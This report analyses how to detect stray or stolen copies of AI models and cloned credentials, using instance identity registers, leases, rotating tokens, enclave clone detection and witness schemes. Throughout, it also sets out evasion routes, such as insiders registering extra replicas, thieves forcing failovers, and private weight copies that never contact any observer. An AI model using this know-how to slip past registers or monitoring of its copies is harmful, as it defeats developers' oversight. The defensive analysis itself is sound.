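The CAIS Action Fund adds that working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also criticises trade associations for demanding tests "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, because such tests require deploying the technology. The associations still have a point about error rates. A prototype can show that a chip can respond to a landmark, but not how many correctly located chips would fail the check across thousands of data centres. A trial that begins with chips at high risk of smuggling, as IAPS suggests to manufacturers, could provide that evidence without a worldwide launch.

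A feature that reports a chip's location could also give hackers a way in. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that would require the Secretary of Commerce to ensure the mechanisms don't create exploitable weaknesses. The draft also excludes consumer hardware and bans features that could disable a chip without due process.

The bill is now likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported plans to add it to the Senate's version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the final text could appear within days. Congress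 has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the chip provisions could still change.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't show which model a chip is running. A thief could rent chips in Tokyo and run stolen weights on them, and the chips would pass every location test. To find the copy, someone would need evidence of what the chips compute, such as attestation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence, but its method doesn't cover computers that the owner hasn't declared.

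## How can a stray copy be told from legitimate replicas?

Location does little to help find a stray copy of a model, because the developer runs the same model in many places. A better method is to give every instance a unique, short-lived identity and compare the instances in use with a register of authorised ones. This can expose a copy that tries to join the developer's service or runs on the developer's machines. It misses a copy that an insider has registered, or one that a thief runs on other machines.

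### How one model comes to run in many places

A popular model receives far more requests than one replica can answer, so the developer runs many replicas. A load balancer sends each request to a replica that has room for it. Autoscaling software starts more replicas when traffic rises and shuts some down when it falls. The developer may also keep standby replicas in another region to take over if a data centre fails.

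Cloud companies also serve models on behalf of developers, as Amazon's Bedrock does with Anthropic's Claude. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* explains how Bedrock spreads requests over several regions to handle bursts of traffic. A customer sends a request from a source region, and Bedrock forwards it to a destination region on a list called an inference profile. The list can depend on the source. For one older Claude model, requests from Ohio can go to Ohio, Northern Virginia or Oregon, but requests from Oregon can't go to Ohio.

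Some Bedrock profiles keep requests within an area such as the United States or the EU, and their lists of regions never change. Global profiles cover all of AWS's commercial regions, including new ones as AWS adds them. With either type, Bedrock may use a region that the customer has never enabled. AWS says it picks the region by current capacity and performance, so two identical requests sent a minute apart under a global profile could run on different continents. The global option for Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 10% less than the standard regional one, which gives customers a reason to accept this routing.

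### Why comparing locations fails

Suppose a developer runs 300 replicas, 50 in each of six regions. A plain simultaneous-presence test compares every pair and raises an alarm if the two are running in different regions at the same time. The number of pairs is

300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850

Each region contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so 7,350 pairs share a region and the other 37,500 do not. The test would raise a false alarm for all 37,500.

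If a thief starts a copy in a seventh region, the copy forms a new pair with each of the 300 replicas, raising the number of alarms to 37,800. Fewer than 1% of them involve the stray copy. Ordinary scaling changes the total much more. If the developer adds ten replicas to one of the six regions, they form 2,500 new pairs with replicas in the other five.

As with API keys, a list of known regions would expose the copy only until the thief rented a machine in one of them. A count of 301 replicas would reveal an extra one only if the developer knew that exactly 300 should be running at that moment, and even then it wouldn't show which one was the extra.

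### Giving each instance its own identity

The developer can restore the single-user condition by giving each instance a unique identity. The developer then checks whether each instance is on the list and whether only one instance is using each identity, instead of whether the model is in two places.

SPIFFE is a set of open standards for giving identities to running software, and SPIRE is a program that puts them into practice. SPIRE keeps a register in which each entry contains a name and the conditions a program must meet to receive it. A condition might specify the machine or the user account that runs the program. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program on a machine rented from AWS gets its identity, in steps that would be the same for a replica of a model:

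1. A helper program starts on the machine and obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine.
2. The helper sends the document to the SPIRE server, which asks AWS whether it is valid. The server can also ask for further details, such as which autoscaling group the machine belongs to.
3. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and sends it the register entries that apply to this machine.
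4. The helper asks the server to sign a certificate for each of those entries. A certificate links a name to a key, and the helper keeps the matching private keys.
5. The replica starts and asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't need a password or API key to do this.
6. The helper asks the machine's operating system about the replica, for example which user account is running it, and compares the answers with the conditions in the register.
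7. If they match, the helper gives the replica its certificate and private key. The replica can now prove its identity to other programs, and it requests a new key before the old one expires.

SPIFFE calls the checks in steps 2 and 6 attestation, but they don't always include a signed statement from hardware. A machine can prove its identity with a key in a security chip, or just with the cloud provider's document. The check on the replica relies on the operating system, so an intruder who controls it could give the helper false answers.

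Conditions such as a user account also don't show which weights the replica has loaded. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement that would tie each AI agent's identity to the signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check the identity and the signature whenever the agent did something critical.

SPIRE doesn't automatically distinguish one replica from another. SPIFFE assigns names to "workloads", and one workload can consist of many instances that do the same job, so all 300 replicas could properly use the same name. To tell them apart, the autoscaling software could add an entry for each new machine that requires the machine's AWS identifier, and delete it when the machine shuts down. If several replicas shared a machine, each would need a further condition, such as its own user account.

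The identities expire after one hour by default, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. A thief who copies a replica's private key can therefore use it for an hour at most, unless they can keep copying new ones. Storing the key in a secure enclave (a sealed-off part of a processor) would make it harder to copy, unless the thief can also clone the enclave.

### Comparing the register with what is running

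The developer next needs a record of what is actually running. Connection logs show which instances have presented an identity. A cloud provider's list of active machines can also reveal instances that have never asked for one. A mismatch between these records and the register can have several causes:

| Mismatch | Theft | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An instance has no entry | A stray copy | The software failed to register a new replica |
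| Two machines use one identity | A thief has copied a private key | Staff have duplicated a machine along with its keys |
| A signed identity has no entry | A thief has stolen the server's signing key | The software deleted the entry too early |
| An entry has no instance | Usually none | The replica has crashed or is still starting |

The third mismatch shows why checking signatures isn't enough. Under SPIFFE's rules, an identity is valid if an authority in the right organisation has signed it. A thief with the signing key could produce any number of identities that pass this test. Comparing those identities with the register would expose them, unless the thief could also add entries to it.

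A search for shared identities has to compare machines rather than connections, because one busy replica may have hundreds of connections open. The search works best if replicas connect directly to the programs they need. If a load balancer or proxy sits between two programs, the replica may have to send a signed token instead of proving that it holds its private key, and SPIFFE warns that attackers can intercept and reuse such tokens. Large AI services depend on load balancers, so they can't always avoid this weakness.

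### How long may two instances hold the same role?

Some jobs need exactly one instance at a time. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) distinguishes jobs where duplication only wastes money from those where it does damage. For example, two replicas that answer the same question add a little to the developer's computing bill, but two billing programs that change a customer's prepaid balance at the same moment may leave the balance wrong.

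A company can assign such a job with a lease, a permission that expires unless the holder renews it. If the permission never expired, a holder that crashed would block the job forever.

Failover, the switch to a replacement when something fails, can temporarily leave two instances in one role. Suppose a billing program in Frankfurt has a 30-second lease. A network fault cuts the program off from the service that grants leases, but not from the customer database. The failover software can't determine whether the program has crashed, so it quickly starts a replacement in Dublin.

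| Time | Frankfurt | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Renews its lease | Not running |
| 1 s | Loses contact with the lease service but keeps working | Not running |
| 10 s | Keeps working | Starts in the same role |
| 30 s | Stops because its lease has expired | Keeps working |

For 20 seconds, two programs about 1,100 km apart act in the same role. Any collision test on the role would raise an alarm, although nobody has stolen anything. A stricter lease service would make the program in Dublin wait until the 30 seconds were up, leaving the job undone while it waited.

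Waiting wouldn't always prevent an overlap either. Kleppmann explains that a program can freeze while it holds a lease, for example while it clears unused data from memory, and some of these pauses have lasted several minutes. When the program resumes, it may carry on as if its lease were still valid. Checking the lease before each change doesn't solve this, because the program might freeze between the check and the change. Network delays can cause the same problem. In an incident at GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late, which is long enough for a lease to expire on the way.

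Kleppmann's remedy is the *fencing token*, a number that rises each time the lease service grants the lease. In his example, the first holder receives number 33 and then freezes. Its lease expires, and the second holder receives number 34. Each holder attaches its number to every change it sends to the database. After processing a change numbered 34, the database rejects any numbered 33. This works only if the database checks the numbers. The etcd project, which makes a program that helps servers coordinate, has published a demonstration in which a client's lease expires and the storage program rejects its outdated request.

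In the Frankfurt example, the database would accept changes from Frankfurt until Dublin's first change arrived, and refuse them afterwards. The token shows which holder is newer, but not whether a holder is genuine. A clone of the Dublin program would also have the newest number, so the database would accept its changes.

Fencing tokens protect the data during an overlap, but the theft alarm still needs an allowance for it. A rough estimate of the longest innocent overlap is

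L + c + D

where L is the time left on the old lease when the replacement starts, c is the largest difference between the clocks, and D is the longest delay to expect from a frozen program or a slow network. With 20 seconds left on the lease, clocks that differ by up to one second and a delay as bad as GitHub's, the total is 111 seconds. An allowance of two minutes would cover this. It would not cover every failover, because Kleppmann warns that there is no reliable upper limit on pauses and delays.

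A two-minute allowance on every alarm would let a thief go undetected for two minutes at any time. The developer can avoid this by keeping roles separate from instance identities. When Dublin takes over Frankfurt's role, it keeps its own identity and its own entry in the register, so two machines with the same instance identity should raise an alarm at once, even during a failover. The allowance need only apply to the role, and only after a failover that the system has recorded. With two failovers a month, it would be in force for four of the month's roughly 43,000 minutes. A thief could still exploit it by causing a failover.

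Replicas in a region that loses contact with the SPIRE server also can't renew their identities. If the helpers renew each one-hour identity after 30 minutes, every replica could survive a half-hour outage. In a longer one, other programs would start to refuse replicas whose identities had expired. Five-minute identities would give a thief less time to use a copied key, but an outage of a few minutes could then shut down a healthy region. A separate SPIRE server in each region would reduce this risk.

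### What the register misses

Even a small gap in the register can produce many false alarms. Suppose the autoscaling software starts 600 replicas a day and fails to register 0.5% of them. The comparison would flag three legitimate replicas a day, or nearly 1,100 a year. Stray copies are probably much rarer than that, so almost every alarm would be false, as with logins. But staff can check these alarms against the scaling software's records, which is easier than finding out whether a user has travelled.

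The developer could also refuse to send customers' requests to any replica without a registered identity. A registration fault would then show up as missing capacity, and staff would have a strong reason to fix it. This doesn't help with copies that serve no customers, such as those researchers start for experiments. To find an unregistered copy of this kind, the developer would have to account for every machine that contains AI chips.

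An insider who can add entries can make a stray copy look legitimate. SPIRE would issue a valid identity to the 301st replica as readily as to the other 300. Loose conditions make this even easier. If an entry accepts any machine in an autoscaling group, the insider can start another machine in that group. The developer could require a second person to approve each entry, but nobody can carefully approve 600 a day. A more practical rule would let only the scaling software add entries and require two people to approve changes to that software. The developer could also look for registered replicas that use expensive chips but handle no customer requests, though an insider could get around this by having the stray copy also do some ordinary work.

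Partner clouds create a different problem, because the partner's software decides where the replicas run. In the SPIRE example, the server checks with AWS that a machine is genuine, which is a good defence against outsiders but not an independent check on AWS. A developer could ask each partner for a signed list of its instances, but would have to trust the partner to list them all. A list of regions, like the one in a Bedrock profile, is not enough because it doesn't include the number of replicas in each.

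Several registers also have to work as one. SPIFFE guarantees that a name is unique only within a "trust domain", the set of programs that share a signing authority, and it generally advises separate domains for different data centres or cloud regions. A developer with six regions and two partner clouds might therefore have eight registers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how to connect such domains by giving each instance a local identifier for use inside its domain and a global one that works anywhere on the internet, with a table linking the two. The developer would still need to monitor all eight domains together to notice, for example, that someone was using a Frankfurt replica's identity at a partner cloud.

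The largest gap is a copy on a thief's private machines, which never contacts the register and doesn't appear in the developer's logs.

### Identifiers for AI agents and chat sessions

Some researchers want AI systems to carry identifiers that outsiders can also check. The best-developed proposal is *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). It compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that plane's maintenance and accident history. The ID would contain or link to information such as who runs the system, what safety tests it has passed and which incidents it has caused.

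Chan and colleagues use "instance" to mean roughly one user's chat session, rather than a running copy of a model. A session becomes a new instance if the user asks the chatbot to regenerate an answer. One replica can serve many sessions at once, and Bedrock can send successive requests from one session to different regions. A session's ID would therefore not show which replica produced an answer, or whether that replica was authorised.

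The IDs would be more useful for tracing what an AI agent has done. If an agent made a fraudulent booking, the hotel could report the ID and investigators could find the session. An API key normally identifies only a user or a device, and only to one service. The IDs could also link an agent to any agents it starts, so investigators could trace many small actions to one source.

Chan and colleagues list three attacks the ID system would have to withstand. An attacker could change an ID in transit, invent one and claim that it came from a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different AI system. They call the last attack "instance spoofing", which amounts to cloning. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. For the third, Chan and colleagues suggest tying the ID to each output, as an existing standard does for information about a piece of content's origin.

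A stray copy could still operate without an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, mainly where AI systems handle money or contact people. They suggest a payment service might limit how many requests it accepts from systems without IDs, but think services should still admit these systems.

NIST is considering identifiers for agents inside companies. Its blog post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. It notes that a central register is hard to maintain when employees run agents on their own computers.

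In an earlier NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents. They ask whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. In its reply, the identity company SpruceID argued for a lasting identity with short-lived permissions, while the Coalition for Secure AI prefers short-lived identities.

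The two ideas can work together to catch clones. A permanent entry in the register would preserve an instance's history, and keys that expire within an hour would limit what a thief could do with them. But a permanent identifier that an agent shows to every website could help those websites track the person who uses the agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what such identification means for users and reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards.

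NIST's work is at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the February paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the practical demonstration was still being planned in November. The February paper limits the first phase to agents that companies control. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and systems that consist only of a language model, and both exclusions would apply to a stolen model that someone offers as a simple chatbot.

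## Can a duplicate be caught without knowing where it is?

A service can catch a duplicate without location data if a counter or secret changes each time someone uses the identity. The original and the clone then hold different values, and a later use by one of them exposes the copy. This works even if the thief is near the owner, but not while the original is idle. It also doesn't work for an ordinary API key, which doesn't change with use. Tying tokens to a key that can't leave the owner's device offers stronger protection, because a copied token is useless without that key.

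### How two copies drift apart

Suppose a login device adds one to a counter at each login and sends the new number to the service. The service stores the last number it accepted and raises an alarm if the next number isn't higher. A thief copies the device when the counter is at 7 and uses the copy while the owner is away.

| Day | Who logs in | Number on record | Number sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
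| Monday | Thief | 7 | 8 | Accepted |
| Tuesday | Thief | 8 | 9 | Accepted |
| Friday | Owner | 9 | 8 | Alarm |

The owner sets off the alarm by logging in four days after the thief's first login. If the owner had been away for a month, the thief could have used the copy undetected for that month. If the owner had logged in first, the thief's first login would have set off the alarm, because the copy would have sent the same number again. In either case, the alarm shows that two copies exist but not which one is the clone, so the service has to suspend both and identify the owner in some other way.

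A secret that the service replaces at each use works in much the same way, but a thief can't guess the next one. Counters are weaker here because a thief who has extracted the device's key can send any number. They could skip to 50 and get in even if the owner had reached 20, and the service would raise the alarm only at the owner's next login.

Neither method suits a key that many machines share. Two servers that started from the same counter would both send 8, and the service would raise a false alarm. Each server would need its own counter, so the single-user condition applies here too.

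### Signature counters and synced passkeys

A passkey is a login credential based on a pair of keys. The user keeps the private key on a device, such as a phone or a small USB device called a security key, and the website stores the public key. At each login, the device uses the private key to sign a message from the website. The challenge that defeated cloned phones worked similarly, and a clone that includes the secret key passes either test.

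W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, recommends a signature counter. The device includes the counter's value in each signed message, and the website compares it with the last value it stored. If either number is above zero and the new one isn't higher, someone may have cloned the device. The device may instead be faulty, or the website may have processed two logins in the wrong order. Devices without a counter always send zero, so the test can't be used on them.

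ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) describes the kind of attack the counter could reveal. A thief takes a security key, extracts a private key from it, probably destroying the device, and secretly returns a working replica to the owner. The post calls this "rather far-fetched". It also argues that a website must lock the account after a mismatch, because a thief whose login fails can raise the number and try again. The author had only seen websites treat a mismatch as a temporary error, and had never heard of a counter catching an attack. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that few websites benefit from the test.

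Many security keys also use a single counter across all websites, which lets websites recognise the same device by comparing numbers. A shared counter makes a copied key harder to detect too. Suppose a website last received the number 100, and the owner then logs in 20 times elsewhere. If a thief logs in to the first website with 101 and the owner's next login there sends 121, the website will accept both. The thief will set off an alarm only by logging in again with a number no higher than 121.

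Synced passkeys don't use the counter. Apple, Google and Microsoft can copy a passkey to all of a user's devices, so that someone who loses a phone can still log in. For the counter to work, the devices would have to agree on one number at all times, even when some were offline. According to the blog post *Passkey has a theft detection feature*, all three companies send zero instead. The post presents this as a broken safeguard, whereas ImperialViolet considers the counter a waste of effort. Both agree that the counter can't detect a stolen copy of a synced passkey.

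The August 2026 version of the standard still recommends counters, but testing tools are adapting to their decline. Web developers test their login pages with a simulated device that raises its counter at each login. In a W3C discussion in January 2026, Miller proposed an option to stop the counter from rising, which could later become the default.

### Refresh tokens that work only once

Rotating secrets are more common in OAuth, a system that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program gets an access token, which may last for minutes or hours, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. A thief with the refresh token can also keep getting new access tokens.

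IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* requires protection for refresh tokens in programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as phone apps and web pages. The service must either tie the token to one copy of the program or replace it at every use, which is called rotation. Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation* describes what happens after a theft:

1. A thief copies refresh token 1 from the owner's program.
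2. The program uses token 1 and receives refresh token 2 with a new access token.
3. The thief tries token 1. The service recognises it as used and cancels the whole token family, meaning every refresh token that descends from the same login.
4. The service refuses the thief's request. The owner's program carries on until its access token expires, and then the owner has to log in again.

If the thief uses token 1 first, the thief can use the account until the owner's program next tries to refresh, which triggers the cancellation. In either case, the service can't tell the thief from the owner, so it cancels the newest token whoever holds it.

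A patient thief can avoid the alarm. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* describes malicious code that runs inside a web page and copies the current tokens about every ten seconds. The thief waits until the user closes the page, then uses the latest refresh token. The owner's program never presents that token, so the service never receives it twice. The code can also delete the program's own tokens so that the thief doesn't have to wait.

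Honest users can set off the alarm too. If the service sends a new refresh token and the reply gets lost, the program still has only the old one. When it tries again with that token, the request looks the same as one from a thief using a stolen token. If a service handles a million refreshes a day and one reply in 10,000 goes missing, about 100 honest users a day would have to log in again.

Auth0 reduces such errors with a grace period, in which a program may reuse an old token. Auth0's *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token* explains that this covers only the most recently replaced token. Reusing an older one still cancels the family, even within the grace period. However, a thief who reuses the most recently replaced token within that period won't raise an alarm either.

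Duende Software (2024), which makes login software, stopped rotating refresh tokens by default because replies get lost, rotation adds load on databases, and a thief can easily wait until the user is idle. Its conclusion that rotation provides no real security benefit goes too far, because Parecki and colleagues still count rotation as a way to detect a thief who copies the tokens once and leaves. Malware that collects tokens from thousands of computers for resale may work this way, and many of its victims will keep using their accounts.

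OpenAI rotates tokens for people who log in to Codex, its coding agent, with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* explains that Codex keeps its tokens in a file and refreshes them once they are about eight days old. Until then, a copy of the file contains the same tokens as the original. OpenAI tells customers to use each copy on only one machine, because a refresh can fail if another machine has already rotated the token.

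Codex has also had false alarms. According to *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a note on a change to its code, users kept seeing an error that their refresh token had already been used. One cause was a second instance of Codex using the same saved login, which looked to the service like a thief using a copy. An earlier fix had made Codex check whether another instance had updated the saved login before requesting new tokens, and this change closed two remaining gaps.

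None of this protects API keys, which OpenAI recommends for most automated work. An API key stays the same until someone replaces it, so a service could have a thousand copies in use and they would all remain identical.

### Cloned phones in secure messaging

Messaging apps change their secrets far more often. Signal's protocol, which WhatsApp and several other apps also use, gives each message a new encryption key. As two people exchange messages, their apps also mix new random secrets into the keys. If a thief copies one person's phone, the copy should become useless after the two people exchange a few more messages.

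Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues (2020), in *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging*, tested whether this happens in ten apps. In each test, two users exchanged ten messages, and the researchers then made a complete copy of one user's device. The original device exchanged ten more messages with the partner while the copy stayed offline. The researchers then switched off the original and used the copy in its place.

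| App | What happened when the clone took over |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Facebook Secret Conversations, Viber, Telegram X, Threema, Wickr | Messages went through both ways without any error |
| Olvid | The partner's messages reached the clone, but the clone's messages did not reach the partner |
| Signal, Wire | Neither side could read the other's messages, and the recipient saw an error |
| Skype Private Conversations | The app ended the conversation and told both sides |

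None of the apps explained that someone might have copied a device. The apps may have changed since 2020, but the reason for their tolerance still applies. People lose phones and reinstall apps, and some older phones send a message and then fail to save the new key. Cremers and colleagues call this state loss. An app that blocked every conversation after state loss would annoy many honest users, and the developers of one popular app told the researchers they had accepted weaker security for this reason.

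The researchers designed a test that can distinguish cloning from state loss. When two people start a session, their apps derive a shared key for the test. The sender's app numbers each message and adds a code computed with this key. The recipient's app raises an alarm if the code is wrong or the number is lower than the highest it has received. It accepts a repeated number, because a phone that failed to save its last step would send the same number twice.

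With the shared key, the partner's app can detect a clone even when the thief passes it off as a new phone. If the thief tells the partner's app that the old phone is gone and starts a new session, the numbers restart and the thief's and partner's apps derive a new key. When the owner next writes, the owner's app still uses the old key, so the code is wrong and the partner's app raises the alarm. As with a simple counter, the thief goes undetected until the owner writes.

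Allowing repeated numbers leaves a small gap. If both copies stand at 7, the clone can send message 8 and the owner can then send another message 8 without raising an alarm. If the clone goes on to send 9 and 10, the owner's next message will be number 9, which is lower than 10 and will raise an alarm.

Cremers and colleagues used automated proof software to show that their test raises no false alarms, even after state loss. The proof assumes that messages from each device arrive in order, so a real app would have to hold back messages that arrived early. It also assumes that the thief uses the copied app normally and doesn't tamper with its messages. The researchers add that no test of this kind can catch every clone. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) proposes using the messaging server, which already passes on every message, to detect an active attacker automatically.

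AI services would face state loss too. If an operator restores a replica from yesterday's backup, its counter goes back to yesterday's value, and the next request looks as if it came from a clone.

### Enclaves that can't detect a twin

Some programs run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from other software, including the operating system. Intel's version is called SGX. An enclave can use attestation to prove which software it is running, but it has no built-in way to detect whether the machine's operator has started a second enclave with the same software. The two enclaves have the same identity, and they can read the same saved data because the processor derives the encryption key from the machine and the software.

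A common safeguard is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The enclave stores the counter's value with its saved data and refuses data with an outdated value. This stops an attacker from feeding it an old backup but doesn't stop cloning, because two enclaves that start from the newest data both pass the check. If a password manager allows five wrong guesses and saves the tally only afterwards, an attacker who starts 100 copies at once gets 500 guesses.

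Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, analysed 72 designs that use SGX and found that 14, or 19%, were open to cloning attacks. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters, and the other 11 had no protection against cloning or old data. Databases did worst, with nine of the 14 databases analysed being vulnerable. An attacker could send some customers to one copy and the rest to another, so one group wouldn't see the other's changes. The team first published the overall result in 2023, and the 2026 paper explains the attacks in more detail.

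None of the seven machine-learning designs in the study was vulnerable, but the researchers counted cloning as an attack only if it let someone exploit the enclave's stored state. A second copy of a model that only answered questions would not count, even though a developer looking for stray copies would want to find it.

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2023), in *No Forking Way*, present a program called CloneBuster that lets an enclave detect its own clones. It relies on the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on one processor share:

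1. The enclave selects a group of places in the cache. Enclaves with the same software select the same group, and others select different ones.
2. It fills these places with its own data.
3. It repeatedly measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that another program has pushed the data out of the cache.
4. A classifier looks at the pattern of fast and slow reads. Clones keep pushing out each other's data, which produces a different pattern from ordinary programs.

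In tests, CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.999, where 1 would mean it caught every clone and raised no false alarms. It slowed the protected program by at most 4%. It can also allow a fixed number of copies and raise the alarm only when there are more, which would suit an operator who runs several replicas on one machine.

But CloneBuster only detects copies on the same machine, because enclaves on different machines don't share a cache. A developer with replicas on hundreds of servers would not learn about a stray copy on another server. The method also measures an ordinary processor's cache, whereas large models run mostly on separate AI chips.

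### Random witnesses instead of a central observer

Counters and rotating secrets depend on a service that sees every use, but a sensor network can detect duplicates without one by having some devices, called witnesses, compare location claims. *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Parno, Perrig and Gligor, 2005) proposed choosing the witnesses at random, so that an attacker can't predict which devices to capture. Each device signs its location claim and broadcasts it to its neighbours, which check the signature and forward the claim to the witnesses. A witness that receives conflicting claims for the same identity sends both to every device, and the devices stop communicating with that identity.

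The scheme needs surprisingly few witnesses. Let n be the number of devices and w the number of witnesses for each claim. The original and its clone make two conflicting claims. Each witness of the second claim has a chance of w/n of also being a witness of the first, so the probability that the two groups have no member in common is about

(1 − w/n)^w ≈ e^(−w²/n)

If w is the square root of n, this is e^(−1), or about 37%, so the two claims have about a 63% chance of reaching a common witness.

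A second clone adds a third claim. Its witnesses would have to avoid both earlier groups, which contain about 2w devices. The probability of this is

(1 − 2w/n)^w ≈ e^(−2w²/n) = e^(−2)

The probability that no witness receives two of the three claims is e^(−1) · e^(−2) = e^(−3), or about 5%, so the probability that at least one witness finds a conflict is about 95%. In a network of 10,000 devices, each claim needs only 100 witnesses. If there is just one clone, three rounds with new witnesses each time also give about a 95% chance of detection.

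Parno and colleagues' example would do worse than this. Each device has 20 neighbours, and each neighbour has a 5% chance of forwarding the claim to 100 witnesses. On average one neighbour forwards it, but there is a 36% chance that none does. Parno and colleagues treat this variation as negligible. Accounting for it lowers the probability of catching one clone from 63% to about 34% per round. If all 20 neighbours forwarded the claim to five witnesses each, the probability would return to about 63%.

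The researchers also propose a version that uses fewer resources, in which every device along a claim's route stores a copy. If the routes of two conflicting claims cross, the device at the crossing can detect the conflict. In simulations, using five routes from each location caught a single clone 95% of the time.

An AI service could replace the location with the name of the machine an instance is running on. It would still have to meet the scheme's main assumptions:

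1. Each instance has its own identity and signing key, and an attacker can't create new identities. If replicas share a name, their honest claims will conflict.
2. The clone announces itself, and at least one honest neighbour forwards the claim. A copy on a thief's private machine has no reason to do this.
3. An instance stays on one machine during each round. Otherwise an ordinary move would look like cloning.
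4. An attacker controls only a small share of the instances and can't predict or block the witnesses. This would be hard to guarantee if one cloud company ran all of them.
5. Neighbours can check whether a claim is plausible. Sensors can use the range of their radios, but servers would need something like attestation.

Most AI developers would have little reason to use random witnesses. A central observer catches every conflict as long as all claims reach it, and a server can store far more claims than a cheap sensor. Even a developer with eight separate registers of instances could send each claim to all eight. Random witnesses make more sense for thousands of small devices that run a model without a reliable connection to the developer.

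### Keys that stay in the device

All of these tests find a copy after someone has made it. The alternative is to tie each token to a private key that the owner's device never releases. Three mechanisms do this at different points.

| Mechanism | When the device proves that it has the key | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | At every request | Phone apps and web apps |
| Mutual TLS | When it opens an encrypted connection | A company's own servers |
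| Device-Bound Session Credentials | When the browser renews a short-lived cookie | Websites with a login page |

With DPoP ("Demonstrating Proof of Possession"), the program creates a key pair and signs a small proof for each request. The service accepts the token only with a new proof signed with the same key. Duende Software points out that phones can keep this key in secure storage and require a fingerprint or face scan before an app uses it.

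Mutual TLS requires a certificate on each device. Duende Software considers this a major undertaking and probably unworkable for apps used by the general public. Mutual TLS is more practical between servers, where software like SPIRE can issue the certificates automatically.

Device-Bound Session Credentials protect browser logins. The browser creates a key, preferably in the computer's security chip, and the website issues cookies that soon expire. To get a new cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the key. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires, but can't renew it from another computer.

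The protection depends on where the key is stored. DPoP and mutual TLS also work with a key in an ordinary file, and a thief who copies that file can produce valid proofs from anywhere.

A thief may not need to copy the key. Parecki and colleagues explain that malicious code in a web page can ask the victim's browser to sign proofs for the thief. It can also start a new login in the background while the victim is signed in, and tie the new tokens to the thief's own key. DPoP doesn't prevent this, because the service receives a valid login with a valid key. The thief can also send requests through the victim's browser, and these requests look the same as the victim's own.

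Binding stops the most common kind of resale, in which one person steals a token and another uses it on a different machine. It can also reveal the theft, because a genuine token with a missing or invalid proof suggests it was copied, though a software fault could also be the cause. It doesn't help against fraudulent accounts, since whoever runs them can tie each account to their own key.

Adoption is still limited. Duende Software's product has supported DPoP since version 6.3. The IETF's rules allow either binding or rotation for refresh tokens in phone apps and web pages. Websites have only begun to tie browser sessions to devices.

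OpenAI's instructions for Codex show that binding tokens to one computer is not yet standard at AI providers. OpenAI tells customers who need a ChatGPT login on a remote machine to log in on a trusted computer and copy the token file across, which would not work if the tokens were bound to the first computer. The instructions cover only Codex, so other OpenAI products may offer stronger options.

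Customers can add some of this protection themselves by keeping their API key on one server and having their other machines send requests through it after proving their identity with mutual TLS. Duende Software recommends a similar arrangement for web apps, in which a server holds the tokens and the browser never receives them. A stolen API key would still work, but a thief would have to break into that one server to get it, instead of any machine that runs the company's software.

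## Can the test find a stolen copy of a model's weights?

The impossible travel and simultaneous presence tests cannot detect a copy of the weights on a thief's private machine, because nobody else sees the copy running. People discovered past leaks when someone posted a model online or a company investigated a break-in. A developer can make the tests useful by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to approved machines, but this stops working once a thief has the decrypted weights.

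### The four conditions applied to a file

Suppose a thief copies a weights file from a developer's data centre and runs it on computers in another country. The original file stays where it was, and the developer's replicas keep answering customers.

The tests need an observer who can see both the developer's copy and the thief's, and in this case there is none. Running a weights file requires no one's permission, so the thief's computers present no credential and send the developer nothing.

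The other three conditions can't make up for this. The developer's own replicas already break the single-user condition. Accurate locations and a complete register of replicas are no use, because the developer has no records from the copy to compare with them.

The chance of detecting the copy is roughly

s · h

where s is the chance that someone who could recognise the copy sees it in use, and h is the chance that their test then raises an alarm. On a private machine s is close to zero, so a better test, which only raises h, achieves almost nothing.

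Waiting doesn't help either, because a private copy, unlike a cloned phone, may have no chance of setting off an alarm on any given day. The developer's best chance of catching the theft is while it is happening, when someone has to get into the system, open a very large file and move it out. A travel test can't find the copy afterwards, but it might catch the thief at this stage if they use an employee's login.

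### How past leaks came to light

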